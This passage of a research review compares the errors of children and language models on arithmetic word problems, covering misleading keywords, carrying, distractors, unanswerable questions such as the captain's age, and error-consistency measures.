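While preparing the problems, the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the grammar and change nothing else, but it sometimes turned an inconsistent comparison into a consistent one with the same meaning. They discarded those problems. People who retell inconsistent problems correctly often make the same change. The model could evidently rearrange such a sentence without losing its meaning, at least sometimes. This makes a failed rearrangement a plausible source of error, though it does not show that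 models rearrange sentences when they solve problems.

A footnote in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* correctly reports the finding by Hegarty et al. that unsuccessful solvers relied on keywords, but the paper's Appendix C appears to reverse this finding. The summary of the experiments by van der Schoot and colleagues agrees with the footnote. If models do follow keywords, they therefore resemble the students who struggled with inconsistent problems.

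### Hegarty's problems and an imaginary child

Opedal and colleagues also tried eight pairs of problems from Hegarty's research. It helps that people wrote these problems and other people solved them, but eight pairs are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. One extra wrong answer changes the gap by 12.5 points, so an effect as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 18 points would typically mean just one or two extra wrong answers. A simple test would find a significant difference only if a model solved just the consistent version in at least six of the eight pairs and never just the inconsistent version. The problems date from the 1990s, so they may also have been in the models' training data.

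Another variation told models to think step by step "as a grade-school child would". Mixtral 8x7B Instruct did slightly better with this prompt, scoring 88.6% on consistent problems and 72.4% on inconsistent ones, although imitating a child's thinking would be expected to lower accuracy and perhaps strengthen the effects. The consistency gap hardly changed for LLaMA2 13B Chat (38.2 points), grew from 20 to 32 points for base Mixtral, and shrank from 22 to 15 points for base LLaMA2 13B. The researchers conclude that the results were much the same as with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

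The prompt also did not produce a clear carry effect, which children do show. Telling a model to reason like a child therefore does not seem to make it perform like one, although a longer description of the child or examples of children's work might have more influence.

### Comparisons and transfers

Children generally find change problems easier than compare problems, even when both require the same calculation. If Alice has 5 apples and gives Bob 3, a child can count how many she has left. If Bob instead has 3 fewer apples than Alice, the child has to match one set against another. Opedal and colleagues generated 500 pairs of problems, each made up of a change problem (which they call a transfer problem) and a compare problem with the same names, numbers and calculation.

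When answering directly, all eight models in the table did 4 to 15 points better on transfers. With step-by-step prompting, the gap was 14 to 31 points for the four instruction-tuned models. The base models were less predictable. Mistral 7B did 9 points worse on transfers when it reasoned step by step, but 22 points better when the prompt mentioned a child. A difference that reverses when a few words are added to the prompt is weak evidence about how a model understands problems.

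The test also mixes the difficulty of having more comparisons with the difficulty of misleading keywords. The program chose at random whether to word each comparison consistently or inconsistently, so about half of the comparisons had a misleading keyword. The chance that a problem has at least one is 50% with one comparison and 97% with five. The transfer problems had no comparisons, so they had no inconsistent wording.

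A rough calculation suggests that misleading keywords could explain the whole gap between transfer and comparison problems for the instruction-tuned models. In the consistency test, inconsistent wording made Mixtral 8x7B Instruct fail about 16% of the problems it would otherwise have solved. If half of all comparisons have this wording and each has the same effect, the average loss would be about 8% per comparison and about 22% over problems with one to five comparisons. The model's actual loss was smaller, at about 15%, as its accuracy fell from 98.2% on transfers to 83.8% on comparisons. The same calculation overestimates the loss for the other three instruction-tuned models.

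The estimate assumes that errors on different comparisons are independent and that the two tests used equally difficult wording. It does not show that comparisons are as easy as transfers for these models. To test whether they are, researchers would have to compare transfers with only the consistent comparisons. The result may be the consistency effect again, so it is not clearly a second similarity between children and models.

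### Carrying in people and models

To add 14 and 39, a person adds 4 and 9 to get 13, writes the 3 and carries the 1 to the tens. Adding 11 and 12 requires no carrying. The equivalent in subtraction is borrowing, as in 34 − 19. In *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance*, Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues (2020) describe good evidence that carrying and borrowing slow children and adults down. They expected the same in word problems, but knew of no earlier study that had tested it systematically. Psychologists attribute the effect partly to working memory, because a person has to remember the carried digit while calculating the next digit.

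For this test, Opedal and colleagues changed only the numbers in a one-step comparison problem. One version required at least one carry or borrow and the other required none, but both had the same answer. All numbers had three digits, since children may know the answers to easier sums by heart.

Most differences were small, and for Mistral and Mixtral they never exceeded 3 points in either direction. But all four LLaMA2 models did 5 to 7 points worse with carrying when they answered directly. Each of these differences would be fairly unlikely if carrying had no effect (p-values between 0.009 and 0.03). With step-by-step prompting, however, the losses disappeared, and two of the four models did about 5 points better with carrying.

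Carrying can still cause errors even when the average difference is near zero. Children learn to add from right to left, but a model normally writes the hundreds digit of an answer first, so it has to work out any carry before writing the lower digits. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested how far ahead models could look when adding three-digit numbers. In 252 + 163, the tens digits alone (5 and 6) show that there is a carry into the hundreds. Mistral and Google's Gemma handled such sums well.

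When the tens digits add up to 9, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on whether the units carry. In both 256 + 142 and 256 + 147 the tens digits are 5 and 4, yet the first answer is 398 and the second is 403. The models tended to fail on sums like these, with or without a carry. If the digits are random, the tens digits add up to 9 in 10 of the 55 combinations that don't produce a carry by themselves. Opedal's comparison of sums with and without carries could therefore have missed this difficulty, because both groups probably contained some hard sums.

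Stronger models make related mistakes on longer numbers. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the addition errors of three models from 2025: 88% for Claude Opus 4.1, 63% for GPT-5 and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first is misaligning the digits of the two numbers. The second is a "close carry" error, in which the model carries when two digits add up to 9 or fails to carry when they add up to 10. The close carry errors largely fit a fixed chance p of failing at each close carry, so a sum with n close carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a model would get through ten close carries about 90% of the time.

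The hardest sums for a model may be among the easier ones for a child. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model from different stages of training were right 97% to 100% of the time when a carry passed through every digit, as in 678 + 543, but only 66% to 74% of the time when the digits merely suggested a long carry. A child who has to remember a carried digit at every step would probably find the first kind harder. Carrying can cause errors in both children and models, but the evidence suggests that the errors occur on different sums and have different causes.

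### Does the training text explain the bias?

Opedal and colleagues think the consistency effect probably comes from the models' training text. If writers of word problems prefer consistent wording, "fewer" will appear in that text with subtraction much more often than with addition. In three public collections of word problems, they counted 15 consistent comparisons and 3 inconsistent ones.

The count is in line with what we would expect, but it is weak evidence. Even if the 18 comparisons were a random sample, the true share of consistent wording could be anywhere between about 59% and 96%. Three collections of word problems are also a tiny part of a model's training text, and the share could be different in the rest. Most importantly, the count does not show whether the wording in the training text affects the model's errors. A stronger test would be to train copies of a small model on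 texts that differ only in their share of inconsistent comparisons, and check whether the consistency effect changes with that share.

The researchers suggest that training text may also explain why there was no carry effect, since problems with and without carrying could be equally common. They would have to count those problems too to check this. They also suggest that adults write most of the text and may have less trouble with carrying. Adults do have a carry effect, as the slower responses described by Daroczy and colleagues show, but people who write problems have time to calculate the answers correctly. By contrast, evidence for the consistency effect in adults is mixed. One study by Verschaffel and colleagues found it in children but not in adults who solved one-step problems.

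Adults can produce a biased text without making errors themselves. They may find it natural to introduce Avery first and then describe Natalie in relation to her. If so, models and children could acquire the same bias from similar material, because textbooks also tend to use wording that matches the operation. People can adapt quickly to such patterns. Daroczy and colleagues warn that when all the problems in an experiment require addition, participants will stop trying to understand the text and just add the numbers.

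An imbalance in the text would not show what the models learned from it. A model might have learned to add when it sees "more", which would be direct translation. Or it might have had less practice building a situation model from inconsistent sentences, and so make more mistakes with them. Either would produce the gap that Opedal and colleagues found.

### Solving problems without the question

Earlier computer systems give a clearer example of direct translation. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) tested systems on word problems with the question removed. The systems were neural networks, smaller than chatbots, that had been trained on complete word problems to turn each text into a calculation.

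On a collection called MAWPS, the best system solved 88.7% of the complete problems and 77.7% when the question was removed. On the more varied ASDiv-A, its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 64.4%. Always using the most common form of calculation would have solved only about a fifth of the problems in either collection, so the systems must have found other clues in the story.

Some of those clues are reasonable. If someone has 8 pens and gives away 3, a person could also guess that the missing question asks how many are left. The result is evidence that the problems were predictable and that the systems took advantage of this, but not that they ignored the question. With the question included, the best system solved 63% of the ASDiv-A problems that it could not solve without it.

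Patel and colleagues then built a system that received the words of a problem without their order, so it could not work out who gave what to whom or build a proper situation model. It still solved 77.9% of the problems in MAWPS and 51.2% of those in ASDiv-A. It usually based its calculation on a single word. When John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, the system focused on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. In a version where the total was 24 letters and the number of houses was unknown, it again focused on "every" and multiplied, which gave 72 houses instead of 8.

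Failure to rearrange a comparison cannot explain that error, because the problem doesn't compare two people. The system followed a keyword. Its success shows that a solver can get more than three-quarters of a standard collection right without working out the situations the problems describe. It does not show that today's language models work the same way, and Patel and colleagues did not claim that even the other systems of 2021 did. To make such shortcuts less useful, they wrote a harder collection, SVAMP, by varying existing problems. The best systems solved fewer than half of its problems.

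One of their examples also shows how the question can determine which number is a distractor. Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. If the question is how many pens Jack has now, Mary's 5 is irrelevant and the answer is 8 − 3 = 5. If the question is how many Mary has now, Jack's 8 is irrelevant and the answer is 5 + 3 = 8. A solver who does not use the question cannot reliably tell which number to leave out.

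### Keywords and distractors together

Opedal's problems do not test the ability to ignore irrelevant information, because they contain no added distractors. A solver who used every number and followed every keyword would solve the consistent problem about Avery's desks, because "bought" suggests adding 18 and "fewer" suggests subtracting 16. The consistency effect therefore does not directly show whether models use numbers they do not need, or whether the models most easily misled by keywords are also the most easily misled by distractors.

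Adding an unneeded number to the matched pairs would show how the two difficulties combine. If the inconsistent problem also mentioned that Avery's office has 3 floors, researchers could use the wrong answers to tell the two mistakes apart, as in the marble problem. The Iranian and Czech studies of sixth graders already crossed distractors with misleading keywords, so researchers could give the same problems to models and compare the models' wrong answers with the pupils'.

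## Why do children and models answer questions that cannot be answered?

In the captain problem, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the solver has to give the captain's age. Most young children who are given the problem in class answer with a number, usually 36. Unlike the marble problem about Mia and Ben, which can be solved by ignoring the pockets, the captain problem has no answer, so the solver must ignore every number and object to the question. Language models also answer many questions that have no answer, though they reject obvious nonsense more often than problems with one missing fact.

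### How old is the captain?

A team of mathematics educators in Grenoble published the problem in *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980). One member tested the team's assumption that children check whether the information in a problem fits the question. Of 97 pupils in the second and third years of primary school, 76 (78%) worked out an age from the numbers of animals.

The Grenoble team then gave similar problems to 13 classes. In one problem, a classroom has 7 rows of 4 tables, and the question is how old the teacher is. After each problem, the pupils had to write what they thought of it.

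| Response | Aged about 7 to 9 (171 pupils) | Aged about 9 to 11 (118 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an age from the numbers, expressed no doubt | 127 (74%) | 23 (19%) |
| Gave an age from the numbers, expressed doubt | 16 (9%) | 13 (11%) |
| Said that the question has no answer | 20 (12%) | 74 (63%) |
| Estimated an age without the numbers | 0 | 5 (4%) |
| Wrote nothing | 8 (5%) | 3 (3%) |

Older pupils elsewhere have done worse. Vlassis and Demonty (2015), in *Le problème de l'âge du capitaine*, report a student's thesis in which 71% of 76 pupils near the end of primary school in Luxembourg answered 36. Asking the French pupils for their opinion may have encouraged them to object, but it doesn't seem to have helped the younger ones, who gave ages at least as often as the original 97 pupils.

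Some children used what they knew about how old a shepherd could be to choose an operation, so they were doing more than combining numbers. A French pupil given a problem about 125 sheep and 5 dogs rejected 130 and 120 as too high for a shepherd's age and chose 125 ÷ 5 = 25, without being sure it was right. Kaplinsky's *How old is the shepherd* describes informal interviews with 32 eighth graders about the same numbers. Twelve answered 25, four more tried the division but got it wrong, and nobody multiplied.

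The story also affected whether children answered. In one French class of 28, nine pupils refused to work out a captain's age from sheep, but then used a question about tables to calculate that their teacher was 7 × 4 = 28. A boy called Peter found the question about the teacher "less stupid". Tables belong in a classroom and 28 is a believable age, so the problem looks more reasonable, although it is also impossible to solve.

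### The rules of a school exercise

Alan Schoenfeld, an American researcher in mathematics education, called this behaviour the suspension of sense-making. Strohmaier and colleagues explain that pupils may know the answer is absurd but believe that school mathematics does not have to make sense. In the French interviews, a child gave his age as 20 in a problem about pencils in his pocket. When the adult pointed out that the child knew he was not 20, the child replied that it was the adult's fault for giving him the wrong numbers.

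Guy Brousseau, a French researcher, suggested that pupils might behave like this because of the didactic contract, his term for the mostly unspoken expectations that teachers and pupils have of each other. Pupils expect the teacher to set problems they can solve, and the teacher expects them to produce an answer. Objecting to the captain problem would mean accusing the teacher of breaking the contract, so a pupil who keeps to it answers 36.

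Vlassis and Demonty list beliefs that fit this account. Pupils think that every problem is correct and complete because someone in authority set it, that it has one exact numerical answer, and that they can find the answer by calculating with all the numbers. They have little reason to doubt these beliefs, because ordinary lessons rarely include problems with missing or unneeded information.

Brian Greer in 1993, and Lieven Verschaffel and colleagues in 1994, studied less extreme problems, in which a calculation gives an answer but everyday knowledge shows that it is wrong:

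- Steve has 4 planks, each 2.5 metres long, and wants planks of 1 metre. The calculation 4 × 2.5 gives 10, but he can cut only two from each plank, so he gets 8.
- A man wants to stretch a rope between poles 12 metres apart by tying together pieces of 1.5 metres. The calculation gives 8 pieces, but the knots use up some of the rope, so he needs more.

Four containers of 2.5 litres would fill ten one-litre bottles, so a solver cannot tell from the numbers alone whether 10 is right. The solver also has to consider whether the leftovers can be joined together. A child could get the planks problem wrong by failing to consider this, or could consider it and still answer 10 because they think the teacher wants that answer.

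### Can using every number be sensible?

People normally mention only what matters. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which listeners assume that what a speaker says is relevant. On this pragmatic account, a child uses all the numbers in an exercise because they assume each one is relevant. If the teacher mentions 26 sheep, the child infers that the sheep have something to do with the answer.

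If the account is right, at least some children who answer will know that something is wrong. The French results support this for older pupils, since 13 of the 36 who gave an age also expressed doubt. Among younger pupils, only 16 of the 143 who gave an age expressed doubt, even though the researchers had asked for their opinion. Perhaps the others did not dare to criticise a problem from an adult, but many may not have noticed anything odd.

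The Grenoble team thought pupils were not checking whether the information was relevant. As evidence, they noted that the problems children invent always have the right form but do not always make logical sense. This differs from the pragmatic explanation, because a child who never considers relevance has not inferred that the sheep are relevant.

A better test is to change what pupils can assume about the task. DeFranco and Curcio did this in 1997 with a division problem about transport. Sixth graders solved it as a written exercise and later had to phone to order minivans for an outing. Far more of them allowed for the leftover passengers on the phone than on paper. The same pupils could evidently make sense of a remainder, although the phone call also made the situation easier to imagine.

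Written problems of this kind are hard even for older pupils. If 1,128 soldiers travel in buses that each hold 36, they need 32 buses, because 31 would leave 12 soldiers behind. Vlassis and Demonty report that in a 1983 study, 23% of a representative sample of 13-year-olds gave this answer, while 48% failed to round or rounded wrongly.

Warning pupils has helped less than changing the setting. Also in 1997, Yoshida, Verschaffel and De Corte told some pupils that the problems might be harder than they looked, but this had little effect on how realistic their answers were. If pupils ignored reality only because they trusted the teacher, a warning should have helped more. But a general warning doesn't show where the difficulty lies, so pupils might have believed it and still missed the problem with the planks.

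A child can also answer 36 as a joke. Wu reported for the *South China Morning Post* that a school in Sichuan set the captain problem for fifth graders, and that education officials defended it as a test of critical thinking. One pupil answered that the captain must be at least 18, the legal minimum for operating a vessel. Another wrote that the captain was 36 and so narcissistic that he kept one animal for each year of his age.

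### Adults and the empty box of dirt

Adults outside school also calculate when they don't need to. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, asked participants how many cubic feet of air are in an empty box 3 feet deep, 3 feet wide and 3 feet long, and 70% correctly answered 27. When they asked other participants about dirt instead of air, 54% still answered 27 and only 26% correctly answered 0.

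Another of their problems resembles the distractor problems given to children. In it, Joey buys a pack of chips. A bottle of water costs $3, the chips cost $1 and a pack of gum costs $2, and the question is how much he spent in total. 74% of participants answered $1, and 24% added all three prices. When the prices were $1.05, $0.75 and $1.70, the share who added them rose to 35%.

In the replication described earlier, adults almost never added an unneeded number to a multiplication or division problem. The chips problem is more tempting because all three numbers are prices and "in total" is a keyword for addition. The wording may therefore be as much a cause as the mere presence of numbers.

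The researchers also tested whether people used the prices because they thought the experimenter had chosen them for a reason. They had 602 participants choose the three prices themselves from menus. When the menus offered round numbers, 53% still added the prices, and 68% did when the numbers were less convenient. This weakens the pragmatic account but does not rule it out, since the participants knew someone else had written a question with three prices. Choosing the numbers might also have made people want to use them.

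Harder numbers led to more errors across the three main experiments. In the last one, the share of correct answers fell from 66% with the easiest prices to 41% with the hardest. When Joey had bought everything, it fell only from 98% to 88%, so mistakes in addition explain little of the drop. The pragmatic account does not obviously explain the difference, because the extra prices are equally irrelevant whether or not they end in zeros. But people might take a harder sum as a sign that the question is about addition. Lawson and colleagues found that people rated the harder sums as more impressive to do.

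Most participants who answered correctly said that they had done no calculation. Suspicion also helped, as 62% of those who answered correctly said they had reread the problem partly because they suspected a trick, compared with 22% of those who added the prices. The participants all answered online for small payments, and the effect of harder numbers did not appear in every problem the researchers tried.

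### Five models and 287 problems

Strohmaier and colleagues gave classic problems from research on children to language models. Their 287 problems included 100 each from GSM8K and SVAMP, 48 from mathematics education, and 39 from studies of sense-making such as Greer's and the French one. They sorted the problems into four types:

- The 213 standard problems need only ordinary arithmetic.
- The 27 contextual problems, such as the planks, need everyday knowledge.
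- The 20 weird problems have a solution but an odd story, such as one about Scottish unicorns.
- The 27 nonsensical problems, such as the captain's age, lack necessary information or describe something impossible.

They tested five OpenAI models released between 2023 and 2025. Each model received each problem five times, with only the instruction "You're solving a mathematical word problem". The first author coded all 7,175 answers by hand, and a second person coded 8% of them, with good agreement (κ = 0.84).

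Each answer fell into one of five categories: it was wrong, solved the problem as written, mentioned a difficulty but solved the problem anyway, addressed the difficulty, or declined to give a solution. To be acceptable, an answer to a contextual problem had to address the real situation, and an answer to a nonsensical problem had to either decline to give a solution or address what was missing, for example by stating an assumption. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

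| Problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic sense-making problems | 51.3 | 56.9 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Mathematics education | 79.2 | 84.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| GSM8K | 82.6 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| SVAMP | 78.6 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 |

On the classic problems, the models improved a great deal up to o3 and then hardly at all. Of the 195 answers each model gave, 155 were acceptable for o3 (79.5%) and 156 for GPT-5 (80.0%). The models almost always failed the rope problem, and GPT-5 gave the only acceptable answer.

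The models did better with contextual problems than with nonsensical ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo addressed the real situation in 47% of its answers to contextual problems, and o3 did so in 85%. All five models declined only about a third of the nonsensical problems, mostly ones like the captain's age problem. Even o3 simply solved 29% of them, and in another 16% it noted a difficulty but carried on. GPT-4.1 also carried on when it found that someone had −3 peaches, writing "unusual, but let's continue as per the math".

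Many of o3's failures involved problems that nobody had designed to test sense-making. The researchers had expected all the SVAMP problems to be standard, but found 17 weird and 9 nonsensical ones in their sample. Since o3 solved every standard problem, all 42 of its unacceptable answers on SVAMP came from these 26 problems. A person given a carelessly written exercise might also guess what the writer meant and answer that.

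The study included no children. Strohmaier and colleagues note that o3 solved all the problems they took from PISA, an international school test, while 15-year-olds solved an average of 41% of them. They think models probably also do better than students on the problems that need sense-making, but they have no student answers to those problems to compare.

### When one fact is missing

A reader can see without calculating that sheep do not determine a captain's age, but a missing fact can be harder to spot. If the marble problem stated only that Mia has 4 more marbles than Ben and that her bag has 3 pockets, a solver who used every number might answer 7. The best reply would be to say that Ben has 4 fewer marbles than Mia, or to ask how many Mia has.

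Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on both kinds of problem in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They made mismatched problems by attaching the question from one SVAMP problem to the story of another, so a story about Paco's cookies might end with a question about how many pencils someone has. They also removed one necessary number from GSM8K problems and had people check that the resulting problems had no solution. The table gives the percentage of problems that four of the models declined to answer or asked about.

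| Model | Mismatched question | One number missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 46.9 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | 93.0 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3 | 16.5 |

These models could usually tell when a question had nothing to do with the story, but they did much worse when the problem looked normal. This was true of the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as well as GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, so longer reasoning did not reliably help.

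The reasoning models often wrote that something might be missing. DeepSeek-R1 did this for 95.5% of the GSM8K problems with a missing number, on average by about its second step, yet it declined only 16.5% of them. Like the older French pupils who had doubts but still gave an age, it usually answered despite noticing a problem. GPT-4o classified the responses, and one doubtful step in a long response was enough for it to count as expressing doubt. The 95.5% figure would be more informative if we knew how often the model expresses similar doubts about complete problems.

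*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found both failures. The models tested declined to answer between 18.6% and 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. After further training on such questions, a version of Qwen 3 detected that information was missing in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%.

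Missing or contradictory information can also be hard to find because the mathematics is hard. For a benchmark of research-level mathematics, *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 99 flawed problems that mathematicians had submitted by mistake. The best of 11 models, GLM-5, identified the flaw in 49% of its attempts, and several others, including GPT-5, did so in just over 40%. But GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in three attempts for 74% of the problems, so it could find many of the flaws, but not consistently. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

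### Learning that every problem has an answer

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer is correct. If every training problem has a solution, the model never earns a reward for declining to answer.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of such training on four small models. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. After training on solvable problems only, one version of Qwen 2.5 declined to answer 1% of a set of unanswerable word problems. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, the same model declined to answer 81%, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 88% instead of 90%. Two of the other models improved about as much, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined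 to answer only 4%.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a finer measure. When a problem lacks a needed fact, its score rewards a model most for asking about the fact, less for giving a formula that includes it, and least for just declining, and it penalises inventing facts. Training Qwen 3 8B only on solvable problems raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 84% to 94%, but lowered this score from 23 to 9.

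This is stronger evidence about cause than we have for children, because researchers can train the same model in different ways and compare the results. The finding resembles what Brousseau's contract would predict for a pupil who has only seen problems with answers. But a model can learn that declining is not rewarded without any idea of what a teacher expects, so the similarity does not show that children and models answer for the same reason.

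Models may also learn conventions of communication from human-written text. In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write word problems for the same equations arranged in two mathematically equivalent ways, then work out the equations from the word problems. It recovered the original arrangement 52% of the time and almost never produced the opposite one. The arrangement therefore affected how GPT-4o wrote the problems, and GPT-4o could detect it there. A model sensitive to such cues might also treat the mention of a number as a hint to use it, although the researchers did not test this.

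### Do models make sense of word problems?

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that models do not make sense of word problems, but their data show only that five models from one company often answered nonsensical questions without objecting. The instruction told the models that they were solving a word problem, which implies that there is something to solve. The researchers expect that prompting or training models to check the context would improve the results.

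The rest of their argument, described earlier, is that a program producing text token by token never builds a situation model. But all five models produce text this way, so the architecture cannot explain why acceptable answers to the classic problems rose from 51% to 80%. If this architecture ruled out sense-making, something other than sense-making would have to explain the improvement.

o3 may have solved the classic problems from memory, since they have been in print for decades, often alongside a discussion of why the obvious answer is wrong. Strohmaier and colleagues wrote new versions of the PISA problems in case the models had seen the originals, but they used the classic problems as published. Testing o3 on new problems with the same catch as the planks problem would show how much of its success depends on recognising the classic ones.

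The researchers also suggest that models use the context only when they cannot solve a problem otherwise. The planks problem is hard to square with this view, because 4 × 2.5 gives 10, an ordinary answer. A model that replies 8 has used something beyond the numbers, whether it worked out what happens to the offcuts or had memorized the problem.

Failing nonsensical problems is not good evidence that a solver cannot build a situation model. The pupils who ordered minivans by telephone could make sense of a remainder, although many had not done so on paper. Likewise, a language model that answers a problem with a missing number may have represented the situation but still given a number because its training rewarded numerical answers.

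Strohmaier and colleagues also suggest that training is a cause, because most collections of word problems contain standard problems with one numerical answer and so give models little practice in questioning them. Experiments by Song and colleagues and by Tong and colleagues support this explanation. Changing the training problems made models with the same architecture far more likely to decline to answer, which makes the architecture a less likely cause.

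## Are the errors of children and models alike?

Several features that make word problems harder for children also make them harder for language models. Much less is known about whether the two give the same wrong answers, because researchers have rarely set children and models the same problems. The few direct comparisons come mostly from multiple-choice tests, and their results are mixed.

### Seven features compared

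In the table, "alike" means only that a feature has a similar effect on accuracy in both groups.

| Feature | Children | Language models | Comparison | Same problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading keyword | More errors | More errors in most tests of 2023 models | Alike | No, except eight pairs that undergraduates also solved |
| Distractor similar to the needed numbers | Harder to ignore | Harder to ignore | Alike | No |
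| Position of the distractor | Affects some children's success | Not varied in the main tests | Untested | No |
| Size of the numbers | More errors with harder numbers | More errors with larger numbers | Alike | No |
| Number of steps | More errors | More errors | Alike | No |
| Carrying | Slower and less accurate | Little average effect, but errors on particular sums | Different | No |
| Unanswerable question | Most younger children answer, many older ones object | Models usually object if the question doesn't fit the story, but often answer if one fact is missing | Different for younger children if the question doesn't fit, untested if one fact is missing | A few classic problems, in separate studies |

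Some of these similarities are almost inevitable. A solver that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 90% of one-step problems but only 66% of four-step problems, whatever strategy it uses. On Prama and colleagues' Bangla school problems, every model's accuracy was below 50% when a problem needed four or more steps. Children also do worse on problems with more steps, but that is weak evidence that they and the models share a strategy.

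The effect of misleading keywords is more informative, because the two versions of a problem have the same length, numbers and calculation. A solver that worked out the situation equally well from either wording would score the same on both versions.

The evidence on numbers is harder to compare because the Czech pupils described earlier had trouble with unfamiliar decimals, whereas studies of models have mostly used larger whole numbers. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) changed the numbers in word problems and found that models often got the arithmetic wrong. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) took calculations that models had got wrong while solving word problems and gave them to the same models without the word problems. The models then did much better.

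Dutch pupils, by contrast, did about equally well on one-step calculations with and without a story. The apparent difference between pupils and models may come partly from how the models were tested. The researchers retested only calculations that the models had already got wrong, and some of those errors would have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. A fair test would also repeat the calculations inside the word problems.

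### Do they fail on the same problems?

A feature of a problem can lower two solvers' accuracy equally even if they fail on different problems. Error consistency (κ) measures how much their failures overlap beyond what chance would produce.

Suppose a child solves 80 of 100 problems and a model solves 70. If their failures are unrelated, both will be right on about 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the problems and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the expected agreement is 62%. If they actually agree on 74%, then κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32, and they both fail on 12 problems instead of the 6 expected by chance.

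Even if the model failed on every problem the child failed on, it would fail on ten more, so their agreement can be at most 90%, which gives a κ of 0.74. A low κ can partly reflect a difference in accuracy, so the best comparison is between children and models that solve about the same number of problems.

Short tests also give unreliable values of κ. With these accuracies, the standard error of κ for two unrelated solvers is about 0.10 on 100 problems and 0.22 on 20. A κ of 0.32 would be good evidence of shared difficulty on the longer test but could easily arise by chance on the shorter one.

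κ can be positive even if children and models don't share a strategy. For example, suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half have difficult arithmetic. If a child and a model each solve 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones, and their failures within each half are unrelated, κ over the whole test is still 0.19, because both fail more often when the arithmetic is difficult. To learn about distractors, researchers would have to calculate κ among problems with similar arithmetic.

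A κ near 0 can also have more than one explanation. The two solvers may use different strategies, which is how Geirhos and colleagues interpret it, or they may be two children who understand every problem and make occasional random slips. It therefore helps to know how well people agree with one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group visual elements, κ between two people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs. Children might agree more or less than this on word problems.

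### Do they give the same wrong answers?

Because error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) also uses misclassification agreement, which is how often two solvers give the same wrong answer on items they both get wrong. In tests with distorted pictures, people's failures coincided more with other people's than with models'. But when the distortion was moderate, several models chose the same wrong labels as people almost as often as other people did. The two measures can therefore give different impressions of the same solvers.

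For school questions, the best evidence that models make student-like mistakes comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that 49% to 59% of models' errors matched students' most common wrong option, well above the 33% expected by chance. But much of this resemblance depends on the test method. The models in those tests saw all the options and chose a letter. When the researchers instead measured how likely a model was to produce each answer without seeing the others, the match fell to between 39% and 44%.

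Liu and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter is closer to what students do, since students compare the options. Seeing the options together might also let a model recognise which one a test writer meant to be tempting. Word problems normally have no options, so the lower figures may be a better guide to them.

Students don't always choose the most common wrong option either. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a question on which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options. A student who gets it wrong has a 30/65, or 46%, chance of choosing the most common wrong option. On a question like this, a model that chose that option 55% of the time would be at least as typical as an individual student. To judge the real results, we would need to know how often students who answer incorrectly choose the most common wrong option across all the questions.

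### Children and models on the same analogies

The study closest to a direct comparison of children's and models' errors on word problems used verbal analogies instead. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 on 872 analogies from an online learning platform.

When asked "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to...?", young children often reply "egg" instead of "chicken coop" because they associate eggs with chickens. This error resembles direct translation in a word problem, since the child responds to a familiar link between words and ignores the relation in the question.

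The models did at least as well as the children, and features that made analogies harder for children tended to make them harder for models too, especially the weaker models. When the researchers removed the first part of each analogy, leaving only the equivalent of "chicken belongs to...?", the models still solved most of them. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do.

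The models' errors, however, were far more like other models' errors than like the children's. The researchers would have missed this if they had looked only at which features caused difficulty. Models and children could also make different errors on word problems, but nearly all the evidence there is about difficulty. We can't tell from the analogy results whether they do, because arithmetic errors may have quite different causes.

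### Models that play pupils

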